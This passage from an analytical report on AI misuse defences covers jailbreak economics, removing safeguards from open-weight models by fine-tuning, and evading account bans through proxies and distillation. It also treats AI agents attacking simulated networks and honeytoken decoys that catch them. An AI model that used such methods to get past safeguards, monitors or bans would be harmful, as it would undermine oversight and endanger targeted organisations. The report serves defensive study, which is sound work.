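| Safeguards add 6 months | 9 months | 2% | 0.2 |
| Same, but the share who persist only halves every 6 months | 9 months | 10% | 1 |
| Same safeguards, but those who persist are three times as likely to succeed | 9 months | 2% | 0.6 |
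| Same safeguards, but software gets past them in a week | about 3¼ months | 18% | 1.8 |

The safeguards prevent 90% of successful attacks under the original assumptions, but only half if attackers are more patient. Clymer and colleagues base their patience estimates on experts' judgement, and there is little evidence to check them against because few people have attempted attacks of this kind.

The calculation also assumes that an attacker's chance of success depends only on the time they spend. But people who persist for nine months may be more skilled or better organised than those who give up after one. If so, safeguards would mainly stop people who were unlikely to succeed anyway, and the estimate would be too low. The fifth row of the table gives an example.

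The last row is the most worrying for a defence based on effort. The safeguards are unchanged, but they lose almost all of their benefit because software does the tedious work for the attacker. A company would notice this only if its red team used the same software. Clymer and colleagues say the red team should have access to whatever real attackers have, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold on black markets.

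Shared jailbreaks cause a similar problem, because the calculation treats attempts as independent. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the extra six months can disappear for every attacker at once. Clymer and colleagues simulate an example in which the risk then takes three months to exceed the company's limit, because attackers still need time to carry out their projects. The company promises to repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it has time to respond.

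That margin depends on the simulation's assumption that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. The simulation also applies to projects that take weeks or months, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a company probably couldn't respond in time to a harm that takes only a few days. They recommend that the company keep testing after release, pay people who report jailbreaks, and buy jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might spend. Someone with $30,000 could afford even a $14,000 jailbreak.

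The safety case covers only one assistant, and an attacker who gives up on that assistant may move to another. The company could correctly conclude that its own product adds little risk, even if the total number of attacks hardly changes. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs, but a developer can still use it to find which of those inputs matter most.

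### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer can't see the prompts, close an account or repair a copy already downloaded. The attacker's chance of being caught by the developer is therefore zero, as it is for a thief guessing passwords from a stolen file. The developer can protect the model only by increasing the effort an attack takes.

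Removing an open-weight model's safeguards usually takes little effort. According to the UK AI Security Institute, basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and users can switch off any separate monitors. Gleave says that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight model and has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak one. Fine-tuning a model is harder to set up. His team usually needs at least a few weeks to prepare its systems for a new model, and an attacker would need enough GPUs.

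Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive such training. They often measure resistance in training steps, each of which adjusts the model using a small batch of text. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers tested these defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

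Hossain and colleagues then tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with special defences. They used nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 settings for each. After the most effective attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model complies with harmful requests, and they lost no more than a tenth of their score on a general knowledge and reasoning test.

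All these defences try to make a model refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried instead to keep it from learning dangerous information. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents that contained terms linked to biological threats from the training data. The stricter filter removed 8–9% of the documents. The models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, with no noticeable loss of other abilities.

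The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. Earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps. In the attempt model, filtering greatly reduces the chance that a prompt succeeds, because the model has much less to reveal. Someone willing to train the model on the missing material for long enough could presumably restore the knowledge, so filtering makes misuse harder but not impossible.

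Each retraining attack of ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $100 if renting each one costs $3 an hour. The 300 million tokens were only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training text. The models resisted these attacks, so a successful attack would cost more, but the experiment doesn't show how much more.

Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information that someone supplied with a question, for example through a search tool. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's handling of harmful topics helped, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested resisted every attack.

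Larger tests may show whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI plans to train filtered models at about $100,000 per run, and later one with 120 billion parameters for about $2 million. OpenAI used some filtering in its open-weight gpt-oss models. Gleave thinks other developers have been slow to adopt filtering because training a model from scratch is so expensive that they don't want to risk ruining the model.

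Open-weight models also limit how long safeguards on closed models remain useful. The UK AI Security Institute cites estimates from 2025 that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Once an open-weight model has a particular dangerous ability, an attacker who wants it has little reason to jailbreak a closed model, whether doing so costs $14,000 or $1 million. The institute calls the time before this happens an "adaptation buffer", in which governments and companies can prepare for misuse. Some preparations take longer than that, and Gleave has heard of hospitals that need more than a year to update their operating systems.

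## Banning accounts that misuse AI services

Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a company that runs a model on its own servers can see what people ask it and close the accounts of those who misuse it. This gives misusers some chance *d* of being caught, but how much that protects against misuse depends on what they lose along with the account.

### From flag to referral

The process usually starts with a classifier, a program that scores conversations for signs of misuse. In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, lists the common responses to a flagged conversation. The company can block the answer, end the session, pass the conversation to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, tell the police. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says its investigators also follow up tips from partners and public sources. They try to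 work out who is behind the activity, and they ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the safeguards.

Each of these steps can fail. A classifier may find nothing wrong with any single conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a studio in China that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps and advertised the service as fully human. These invented people talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

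Reviewers also need a record of the content. A platform for biology researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude accessed the model through a service that kept no such record.

The decision about whether to tell the police can also go wrong. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user, and the company closed the account after a human review. OpenAI said in a letter to the Canadian government that it had not gone to the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the killer had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the killer's name.

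According to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*, OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referring users to the police, so that a similar case would now be referred, and has promised to get better at spotting banned users who return. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI also set up a direct contact channel with the police. Nobody can know whether a referral in 2025 would have prevented the killings. The lower threshold means the police will hear about more people who would never have hurt anyone.

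### The base-rate problem

Misusers are rare, so even an accurate monitor mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10 are misusers, and its monitor flags 90% of the misusers and 0.1% of everyone else. The monitor therefore flags 9 misusers and about 1,000 innocent users. A company that banned everyone it flagged would ban about 111 innocent people for each misuser.

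A second stage of review greatly changes this. Suppose human reviewers confirm 90% of the misusers they see and clear 99% of the innocent users. The table shows who is left after each stage.

| Stage | Misusers left | Innocent users left | Share who are misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Confirmed by a reviewer | 8.1 | about 10 | 45% |
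| Confirmed again by an independent reviewer | 7.3 | 0.1 | 99% |

At ten minutes a case, the first review takes about 168 hours, or a month's work for one person. Reviewing all one million users would take about 167,000 hours, so the company needs the monitor even though its flags are nearly always wrong. But each stage also misses some misusers, and adding the two reviews cuts the share caught from 90% to 73%.

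The last row holds only if the reviewers make independent mistakes. If 50 of the 1,000 innocent users are security researchers whose work looks like hacking, every reviewer who reads the same transcripts may wrongly confirm all 50 as misusers. A second reviewer then helps little without different evidence, such as who employs the user or which other accounts share a payment card.

The company can also respond to weak evidence with something milder than a ban, such as asking users to confirm who they are. Doing this to 1,000 innocent people would cause much less harm than banning them. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers typically match the response to the severity of the threat.

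The true rate of misuse is uncertain because companies can count only the misusers they find. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes one such count, an Anthropic study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to build attack tools such as malware.

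### The distillation campaigns

When a misuser operates many accounts, the accounts are easier to recognise as a group than one by one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using Claude to improve their own models through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid these companies from distilling Claude, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

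Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

The companies used proxy services, which resell access to AI models. When Anthropic banned one account, the service replaced it with another. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so banning one would have reduced its capacity by about 0.005%. The network also mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

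Most of the prompts would have looked harmless on their own. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The campaigns were recognisable because tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt, all aimed at the same narrow ability, came from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronised their requests. Anthropic traced Moonshot's accounts through technical details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and other companies that had seen the same activity confirmed some of Anthropic's conclusions.

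Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Public exposure and bans did not end the campaigns. By September, Anthropic had found further attacks by seven Chinese companies, including all three from February.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
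|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total given |
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |

Some of the increase may come from better detection. But when Anthropic closed the first of Alibaba's two main pools of accounts, which held nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. OpenAI has the same problem. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a distillation campaign it disclosed around the start of October.

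Anthropic has therefore added measures that don't depend on catching each account. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training another model than the full version. Claude Fable's stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking also led Zhipu to stop trying to copy that model's hacking abilities. Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

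### The espionage campaign

A ban deprives a distiller of access they need for weeks, but it can come too late to stop an intruder who needs only a few hours. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

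The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. As with distillation, the pattern of their activity over time exposed them. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack in mid-September 2025 because the activity was sustained, but it doesn't say how long the campaign had been running by then.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic's investigators worked out the extent of the operation. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Ten days is fast for an investigation, but the attack moved faster. In one example, Claude found and exploited a weakness in one to four hours, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes checking its work.

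A ban also can't recover stolen data, and there was evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams. Notifying the victims probably helped them more than the ban did, because they could then look for the intruders and shut them out. Anthropic also improved its classifiers and began building systems to detect such attacks earlier. The report mentions no arrests, and hackers working for a state have little reason to fear arrest by that state's police.

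The later cases in Anthropic's September report leave even less time. One group, suspected of ties to the extortion gang ShinyHunters, took about three hours to go from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems.

### When a new account is cheap

If a banned user can return by paying a fee *r*, a ban adds an average of only *dr* to the cost of each attempt. That fee can be low, as the biology platform shows. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the networks the platform used. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities.

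Suppose a distillation attacker pays $5 to replace an account. Replacing all 24,000 accounts in the February report would then cost $120,000, or less than a cent per exchange. Anthropic could make this ten times as expensive by catching accounts after 67 exchanges instead of 670, or by making each new account cost $50. Doing both would raise the total to $12 million.

Attackers may not even pay for access themselves, because they often steal API keys, the codes that a customer's software uses to connect to a model. Anthropic describes a political hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Blocking a stolen key also cuts off its rightful owner, and the thief only has to find another key.

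Online communities faced this problem long before AI companies. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied it with a game in which randomly matched players choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. If one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything.

When names are permanent, nearly everyone can cooperate if players refuse for one round to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the round before. But if new names are free, a cheat can come back as a newcomer, so established players have to treat all newcomers badly for a while to make starting again unattractive. Honest newcomers suffer too, and each player loses about half a point over their time in the game as a result. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better when there are many players and people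 sometimes make mistakes.

An AI company could apply the same idea by giving new accounts low usage limits for their first month. That would raise *r* for a banned user, but every honest new customer would have to wait too. An entry fee is also a problem, because money matters more to some people than to others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a dollar matters a hundredth as much to rich players as to poor ones. If a $5 fee deters the poor, it would take a $500 fee to deter the rich, and the poor could not afford that.

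### Verified identity and restricted access

Checking identities can raise *r* for dishonest users without charging everyone more. A person can easily get a new email address but not a new passport. Checks also raise *L*, the loss from being caught, because a company that knows a misuser's name can give it to the police or an employer. Anthropic can spare most customers the check by requiring proof of identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale of Claude, and banning users who don't provide it.

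Identity verification doesn't stop everyone. One criminal group in Anthropic's September report used automation to pass identity checks on other websites and tricked real people into completing some of them. When attackers can do this, verification raises *r* only to the price of a stolen or borrowed identity, and any penalty may fall on the wrong person.

Restricted-access programmes go further by offering the most dangerous abilities only to approved users. Anthropic favours them for advanced biology because a classifier often can't detect a scientist's intent. It describes researchers who used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or to weapons. Its classifier let most of this work through by design, because it was meant to stop novices from making known biological weapons.

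Such programmes also reduce the base-rate problem. Suppose the service approves 5,000 people and one misuser gets in. The same monitor would produce about 5 false flags and have a 90% chance of catching the misuser, so roughly one flag in seven would be correct, instead of one in 112. Reviewers would have time to investigate each flag thoroughly, and a misuser who was caught would lose access that had taken effort to obtain. However, Anthropic reports that some groups target AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes to get at restricted models.

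Demanding identification from everybody can deter or exclude legitimate users. Friedman and Resnick note that an online support group for people with AIDS could not work without some guarantee of anonymity, and people ask chatbots about equally private matters. Whistleblowers and political dissidents may also have reason to hide their names. A passport check excludes people without suitable documents, and a programme that admits only established institutions would exclude capable researchers who work alone.

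Friedman and Resnick proposed a compromise, a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once. An intermediary checks the person's identity and certifies the pseudonym without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside. A service can then ban the pseudonym without learning whose it is. Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, considers a related approach to abuse and ban evasion in online discussions. Once-only pseudonyms would make an AI company's bans last, but the company couldn't give a dangerous user's name to the police.

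A lasting ban makes mistakes more serious. In the earlier example, one review left 10 innocent people banned along with 8 misusers. Those people lose little if a new account costs $5, but if the ban follows them for life, they may lose a tool they need for work. Even an ordinary ban can be harmful. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* describes complaints in November 2026 from users, some on $200-a-month subscriptions, who said they had lost access to saved chats. These reports are unverified and don't show whether the closures were mistakes.

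Companies that make bans harder to escape therefore need a better appeals process. They could also make some bans shorter. In Friedman and Resnick's game, a single round of punishment is enough once players can't change their names. A month's suspension might work similarly for minor violations, but someone trying to build a bomb should be banned permanently.

### Patient users and shared signals

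The campaigns described here were easy to notice partly because they were so large. Someone who needs only a few dangerous answers can spread the questions over months and several accounts, without producing an unusual volume of requests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that classifiers built from prompted language models are easier to evade when a harmful task is split into harmless-looking steps or across accounts.

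Misuse spread over a long time gives the company more chances to notice it. If a misuser has a 2% chance of being flagged each week, the chance over a year is about 65%. But false flags also build up. A rate of only 0.1% a week would flag about 5% of innocent users in a year, or 50,000 in every million. The company does better if it looks at an account's whole history at once and links accounts that seem to belong to the same person. This means keeping conversation records for longer, including those of the many users who have done nothing wrong.

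A misuser can also divide the work among companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a returning influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video models.

A more recent case shows how little of an operation one company may see. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create the campaign's content.

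Companies can combine weak evidence of misuse by sharing information. Suppose three companies each see activity from the same user that is 20 times as common among misusers as among other users. With one misuser in 100,000 users, each company alone would put the chance of misuse at about 1 in 5,000. If the three signals are independent, together they raise it to about 7%, which is far too low for a ban but high enough to justify a human review.

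Sharing can also raise *r*, because it makes it harder for a banned user to move to a competitor. The biology platform turned to competitors, sending more permissive models the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic now passes technical indicators, such as the network addresses and domains an attacker used, to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Sharing indicators reveals less about customers than sharing names or conversations would, but attackers can change their network addresses more easily than their identities.

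A shared blacklist would be harder to escape, both for misusers and for people who were wrongly banned. If every company copied the others' bans without checking the evidence, one reviewer's mistake could shut someone out of all the leading models. Companies could avoid this by treating another company's ban as a reason to investigate, and by telling each other when an appeal succeeds.

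## Network intrusion by AI agents: tedious obstacles, hard barriers and decoys

An AI company can close the accounts behind an attack, but the organisation under attack may not hear about it until later and depends on its own network defences in the meantime. In guidance published in April 2026, Anthropic says it expects four common controls to become less effective because they only make an intrusion tedious: extra hops between machines, rate limits, non-standard ports and login codes sent by text message. It recommends relying instead on credentials tied to a particular device, tokens that expire and the absence of a network path.

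### Sorting friction from hard barriers

Moving a service to a non-standard port is a form of friction. A port is a numbered channel on which a computer accepts connections, and an administrator can move remote logins from the usual number to an arbitrary one. This was weak protection long before AI, because there are only 65,535 port numbers and a program that checks 1,000 a second gets through them in about a minute.

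Extra hops, the machines an intruder has to pass through one after another to reach the target, are harder to classify. They only add work, which an AI agent can do with little effort, unless they are monitored. Monitoring makes each machine another place to catch the intruder. If each hop has a 20% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack, three hops stop 49% of intruders, however little effort the hops take.

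A rate limit delays an AI agent as much as it delays a person. If a server accepts ten guesses an hour for an account, trying every four-digit PIN takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A patient attacker can wait that long. Trying every password of eight random lowercase letters would take more than two million years. Whether a rate limit is a tedious obstacle or, for practical purposes, a hard barrier therefore depends on how hard the secret is to guess.

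Text-message codes seem out of place on the list. A six-digit code has a million possibilities and normally expires within minutes, so guessing it is impractical if the site limits the number of tries. Attackers intercept the message or trick the user into typing the code into a fake website. Anthropic's own advice to small organisations gives interception as a reason to avoid these codes. The codes are weak because attackers can avoid having to guess them, not because guessing takes too little effort, although AI does make it easier to trick people.

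Hardware-bound credentials stop intruders from tricking users into giving away a login code, because there is no code to give. The secret key stays inside a laptop or a small security device and works only with the genuine website. An intruder who controls the laptop may still be able to use the key from there.

Expiring tokens protect against slow attackers, but not against those who finish before the token expires. A token is a piece of data showing that a user or program has already logged in. An eight-hour token would not have stopped the group with suspected ties to ShinyHunters, which needed only about three hours, but a 15-minute one might have.

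If there really is no network path between two machines, an AI agent can't get from one to the other over the network, however patient or fast it is. *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, an article from the security company TrustedSec, points out that a better prompt can't give a machine a connection it doesn't have. Noclip mode is a video-game cheat that lets players walk through walls. TrustedSec argues that AI gives attackers no such ability, and that rate limits, lockouts, logging and behavioural detection "still work at machine speed".

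This partly contradicts Anthropic, which lists rate limits among the controls that weaken. But TrustedSec also says that almost no organisation has a single, consistent barrier. Most have years of overlapping products, exceptions and half-finished installations, and AI makes it easier to keep looking for gaps between them. The article's main example is a serious flaw in WordPress, the software behind hundreds of millions of websites. People had been examining the code for more than 20 years before one researcher found the flaw by setting four AI agents to work on it and telling them not to stop when their first ideas failed.

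### The 32-step intrusion

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can carry out a long intrusion by letting them attack simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives results for a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it.

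Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

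Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens. Models kept making progress as they used more tokens, and AISI expected a larger budget to bring further gains. An attacker can therefore keep a model working longer by paying for more computing. Repeating the whole attack also helps. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds three times in ten has a 97% chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts.

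However, AISI says the range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the AI models faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. In the attempt model, the chance of being caught, *d*, was therefore zero. The test measured whether the AI models could do the work, and AISI says the test can't show whether they could break into a well-defended system.

The difference could be large, because a long intrusion gives defenders many chances to notice it. If each of the 32 steps had a 3% chance of setting off an alarm that stopped the attack, about 62% of otherwise successful intrusions would fail. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute said that its ranges still lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests now probably need defenders who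 can detect and counter an attack, even though such tests are much more expensive and depend on the defenders' skill.

### How much easier attacks have become

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits weaknesses, not how well it finds them.

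The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software with Mythos Preview, so the rise may partly reflect more searching. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Earlier AI tools had apparently found most of curl's vulnerabilities already.

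By the end of the year, models could also get through a better-protected network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and no way in left deliberately by its builders. With their safeguards against hacking switched off, the two OpenAI models in the title got through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

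The models found routes that the range's builders had not intended to create, and a company's administrators can likewise leave unintended routes in their own network. A barrier that is hard in a design document may therefore have a gap in practice, and attackers can now search for such gaps with less effort. In December the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which AISI had consulted on its harder ranges, said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

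### Ranges with an active defender

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran similar attacks with and without an AI defender. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own machines. In the two most realistic networks, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and had a map of the network and its administrators' passwords.

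| Network | Defender | Attacker first detected after | Length of attack | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | None | – | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| One company | Opus 4.6 | about 2 hours | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| One company | alias2-mini | about 20 minutes | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | None | – | about 48 hours over several sessions | all |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | ended after 6 h 53 min | 0 |
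| Two organisations | alias2-mini | watched the wrong part of the network | ended after 4 h 39 min | 0 |

As the defender of the company network, Opus 4.6 made the attack take about three times as long but did not stop it. It changed the users' passwords but left default passwords on the monitoring system, whose records revealed the users' new passwords. The alias2-mini defender detected the intruder much earlier but achieved less. It changed no passwords, and after four hours it accidentally locked itself out of its own machine.

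The Opus 4.6 defender did much better in the network of two organisations. It blocked the attacker 16 minutes after detecting it, and the attacker spent the remaining six hours trying unsuccessfully to get back in.

The last run in the table supports TrustedSec's view of rate limits. The smaller model's defence was mostly misdirected, but strong passwords and limits on login attempts kept the attacker out. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ended the run after less than five hours, when the attacker had stopped making progress. In the undefended sessions, which lasted about ten times as long in total, the same model eventually cracked an administrator's password that gave access to six more machines. These defences may therefore only delay a patient attacker. Each result with a defender also comes from a single run.

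Smaller tests, limited to an hour each, showed that defence depends heavily on covering the whole network. On a 30-machine network with no defence, the attacker captured 20 of 30 target files. When only one machine was protected, the attacker still captured between 18 and 21, because it could use other machines with the same weakness. When one defender controlled every machine, the attacker captured none, and the defender's model fees were only about $2.

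But the defender achieved this by blocking connections so broadly that every server became unreachable. A hard barrier is easy to create when nobody needs to get through it, but a real company couldn't block access like this to a website its customers use.

Detection may also remain possible when prevention fails. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) found in tests that AI attackers could change their methods to get past some defences but still left warning signals.

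### The race between delay and response

Slowing an intruder down helps if it gives the defender time to respond. Let *A* be the time from the start of the attack to the first alarm, *R* the time the defender then needs to stop it, and *T* the time the whole attack takes. The defender wins the race if

*A* + *R* < *T*.

The defender can stop the attack only if the rest of it, *T* − *A*, takes longer than the response. Suppose the alarm goes off immediately and the defender needs 6 hours to respond. The defender could stop a person who takes 20 hours to complete AISI's 32 steps, but not an AI agent that finishes them in 4.

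The table starts with a 4-hour attack that sets off an alarm after one hour. The defender again has 6 hours to respond. The table then adds 6 hours of delay in different places. In the last two rows, software does all the attacker's work ten times as fast.

| Situation | First alarm | Attack would finish | Defender stops it | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added delay | 1 h | 4 h | 7 h | Attacker |
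| 6 hours of delay before the alarm | 7 h | 10 h | 13 h | Attacker |
| 6 hours of delay after the alarm | 1 h | 10 h | 7 h | Defender |
| No added delay, but response takes 2 hours | 1 h | 4 h | 3 h | Defender |
| Delay after the alarm is tedious work, done ten times as fast | 0.1 h | 1 h | 6.1 h | Attacker |
| Delay after the alarm is a fixed wait, with other work ten times as fast | 0.1 h | 6.4 h | 6.1 h | Defender |

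Delaying an attacker before the first alarm gives defenders no extra time to respond, because it postpones the alarm and the end of the attack equally. It can still make the attacker give up, or give an administrator longer to notice something by chance. If the administrator has a 9% chance of noticing an intruder each hour, as in the earlier example, they will notice 31% of four-hour attacks and 85% of 20-hour ones. An intruder who spends those hours working on a copy of the software elsewhere avoids this risk.

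The last two rows show why the kind of delay matters. Automation speeds up work but can't shorten a wait that the server enforces. If a company makes every new administrator wait six hours before exporting customer records, an AI agent has to wait too. Honest administrators also have to wait, so the company can use this only for actions that are rarely urgent. The delay also works only if the intruder can't switch it off or bypass it.

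In the company network tested by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, with Opus 4.6 defending, the attack continued for about ten hours after it was first detected, so a human team that needed six hours could have stepped in. With alias2-mini defending, the alarm came much earlier, but the attacker needed only about four and a half more hours to finish, so the same team would have arrived too late.

Defenders can also shorten *R*. Anthropic advises companies to have an AI model investigate every alert first, and to decide in advance who may take a service offline or block a connection. It points out that attackers can have a working exploit within hours of a software update that reveals a flaw, so a response that takes days is too slow.

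### Decoys that raise an alarm

A decoy can trigger the first alarm earlier. A honeytoken is a planted false credential or record, such as a honeyword in a password file, whose use reveals an intruder. Defenders usually assume that honest users never use it, which would make a single use strong evidence of an attack.

In "Honeyquest for LLMs", summarised in *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai tested whether AI models would take such bait. 21 models marked what they would attack in 174 samples of the kind of information an intruder collects, such as lists of files and server responses. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 47 human security testers from an earlier study.

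The models fell for the traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for the people. Suspecting a trap made little difference. Models still attacked 73% of the time even when they had written in their reasoning that something looked like a trap. Claude Opus 4.8 expressed suspicion in 98% of cases and fell for 73% of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick expressed suspicion in 10% and fell for 68%.

If these rates held for each decoy independently, three decoys would catch 99% of AI attackers and 75% of human ones. But some of the gap may reflect the models' willingness to attack more of everything, since they also correctly marked 77.6% of the real weaknesses, against 44% for the people. Decoys made people 22% less likely to go after real weaknesses, but had no statistically clear effect of this kind on the models. *Hacking the Hackers* therefore recommends decoys for detection, but not for drawing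 AI attackers away from valuable systems.

Marking a trap had no consequences for the models in this experiment. hrbrmstr (2026) notes in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered in one step, without tools or memory, and that the test covered only the search for targets. The results conflict with those of an experiment by the decoy company Tracebit, in which telling AI attackers that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. Nobody has yet established whether the environment, the prompts or the types of decoy explain the difference.

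An agent with an easier option may never touch decoys. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a mock database with one real weakness, a web page that leaked a working key. A small AI model ignored all the decoys placed elsewhere, read the leaked key and copied the records in six requests.

Ghifiardi then compared three versions of the system, using another small model for 20 sessions on each.

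| What the web page returned | Sessions in which the agent copied the records | Sessions in which the system cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| A working key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nothing, because the leak was closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak accounted for all the prevention that the experiment could measure. The decoy identified the attacker, which would matter if the network had another weakness for the agent to find. In a separate test, the system refused an intruder's request within 303 milliseconds of the start of a login to a decoy server, which leaves little time for an attack to continue. However, each version was tested in only 20 sessions, so the agent's true success rate against either defence could be as high as 16%. Larger models might also behave differently.

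Ghifiardi also found an exception to the assumption that honest users never touch decoys. An AI agent doing legitimate work had the correct key in its instructions, but it picked up the decoy key, used it and lost access. If a company's own agents ran 10,000 sessions a day and one in 1,000 did this, the company would get ten false alarms a day from a system meant to produce almost none. Ghifiardi recommends limited, easily reversed responses, such as the 15-minute block in these experiments.

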